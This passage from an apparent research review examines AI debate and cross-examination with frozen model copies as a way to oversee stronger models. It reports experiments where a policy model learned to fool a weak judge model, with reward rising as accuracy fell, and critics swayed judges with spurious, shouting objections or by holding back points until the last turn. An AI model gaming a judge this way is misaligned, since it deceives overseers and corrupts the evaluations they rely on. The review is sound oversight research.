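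The proposal is harder to apply to current models, because they do much of their problem-solving in written reasoning that one side produces after reading the debate. Sharing the reading stage would not share that reasoning. In the training experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), both debaters have the same weights, but each reasons before it speaks, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The copies are therefore identical but lack the shared knowledge that the theory requires.

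### Trials in which somebody asks questions

A search found no debate experiments in which a language model was restored to an earlier point in the debate and questioned. It also found no measurements of how often current models contradict themselves when asked the same question in fresh contexts, so the 5% slip rate used above is only an illustration.

Several debate trials include questions, but the speaker answers them in the running conversation, knowing what has happened since it made the statement in question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argue about a story for a judge who may ask them questions, and the prompt tells a debater to reply to the judge "in a way that most supports your argument". The debater knows what it needs its earlier words to mean and is told to use that knowledge, which is the behaviour frozen copies are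 supposed to prevent.

Questions of this kind seem to help little. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a judge ask questions between rounds in preliminary runs with one model. They found no significant effect on accuracy, noted that this matched the 2024 work, and dropped the feature. The result is consistent with the theory behind cross-examination, in which questions are most useful when the answerer does not know why they matter, but it is not evidence for that theory because nobody tested answerers who lacked that knowledge.

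*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) raises a separate doubt, about judges. It gives each debater one of two fixed statements to defend, one true and one false, for three turns of up to 100 words. The design aims to keep debaters from exploiting ambiguous language. Models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward the same position in different words. As the title reports, people corrected their judgments through these debates, but weaker AI models did not. If weak model judges do not change their minds after a whole debate, a quotation from a frozen copy may not persuade them either.

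### What independent answers are worth

Some experiments test a simpler idea that cross-examination relies on, namely that an answer is more informative when the speaker gives it before hearing from others.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one side. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic decided whether it agreed with the solution before anyone gave a speech, so it did not have to take the opposite side. The judge's score gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions. For three of the five pairs of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 under the main prompts. For the other two pairs, it made no measurable difference.

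The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain, and removing the later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. Where debate worked, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims as testimony without checking them. Such a judge would probably treat quotations from cross-examination the same way. Elasky and colleagues tested only finished models and did not address whether rebuttals are useful during training. In June 2026 they added a mathematics setting in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

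*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) shows how quickly models converge on the same answer once they see each other's. Seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 short programs were correct, first alone and then in three further rounds in which each saw the other six verdicts and excerpts of their reasoning. Among the 291 programs for which every reply was readable in every round, the share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of sharing. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved toward the majority the models had been shown. At first, two-thirds of the wrong decisions had drawn dissenting votes, but by the last round every wrong decision was unanimous.

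This was a discussion among judges rather than a contest between debaters, and the unreadable replies came mostly from disputed programs, so the 291 were easier than average. The effect still matters for questioning copies, because if a copy sees other copies' answers, agreement between them may mean nothing. Frozen copies avoid this by design, as long as the questioner leaves earlier answers out of its questions.

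Shu also had the models reconsider their verdicts without seeing each other's, and this alone reproduced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. Models from different companies agreed more after reconsidering on their own, so copies of a single model could well do the same. In cross-examination, asking one copy follow-up questions is therefore a poor substitute for asking a new copy each time.

An early trial at Anthropic had separate debaters but no cross-examination. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that in previous attempts the models did not engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The researchers therefore had two copies of Claude 2 write one argument each without seeing the other's, so neither could shift its meaning in response to an attack. The copies argued for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge could not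 read. Training the debaters and the judge together raised the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

### Training debaters against a judge

The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues are the strongest evidence so far that training with debate can work for capable models. Their model learned to solve competition mathematics problems, and its only reward was the verdict of a weaker judge model. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy reached a higher peak, 74.7% against 72.6%, and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without an opponent and training on the true answers.

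When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer text, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic declared a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw and demanded a verdict. They accept that the critic may lie, because users will see only the first solution, and compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But they worry that the word limit keeps out some real criticisms. Kenton and colleagues report that a smaller parallel project by Wells and colleagues similarly found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

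Neither project let anyone question the critic, although questioning frozen copies seems well suited to exposing false accusations. Suppose a critic says that a ten-line solution contains a fatal error but does not say where. The other side could ask several copies of the critic, restored to that moment, to name the faulty line. Copies that had found a real error would mostly name the same line, while any two copies that picked a line at random would agree only one time in ten. Shared habits would weaken the test, since copies that had found no error might all choose the most complicated line. Such questions would require extra computation at every training step, which may be one reason to try them first on models that have already been trained.

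The prover-estimator training runs by Guan and Hou had no such questions either.

### A different cross-examination from school debating

People who come to AI debate from competitive debating often use "cross-examination" in another sense. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends the rules of American policy debate, in which teams of two argue for about 90 minutes. After each opening speech, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes. The speaker knows everything said so far and can adjust answers to fit it, so this questioning does not commit a debater to a position the way frozen copies are meant to. It can still expose errors and bad citations.

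Another rule from policy debate is more useful, because it addresses a weakness seen in recent AI trials. The post mentions a self-play project in which critics learned to save their most damaging point for the last turn, when nobody could reply. Policy debate forbids new arguments in the final speeches and lets the side with the burden of proof speak last. A commenter who works on AI debate proposed a version for language models, in which an argument must either appear in a side's first speech or respond directly to something new. The commenter also doubted that much more can be learned from human formats. Under strong pressure to win, the most competitive ones have turned into games that outsiders hardly recognize, and requiring each side to give its full argument in its opening speech would confine debate to the class MA, as Barnes had noted in 2020. Having both sides speak at the same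 time, as in the 2020 rules, removes part of the advantage of speaking last without restricting debate to MA.
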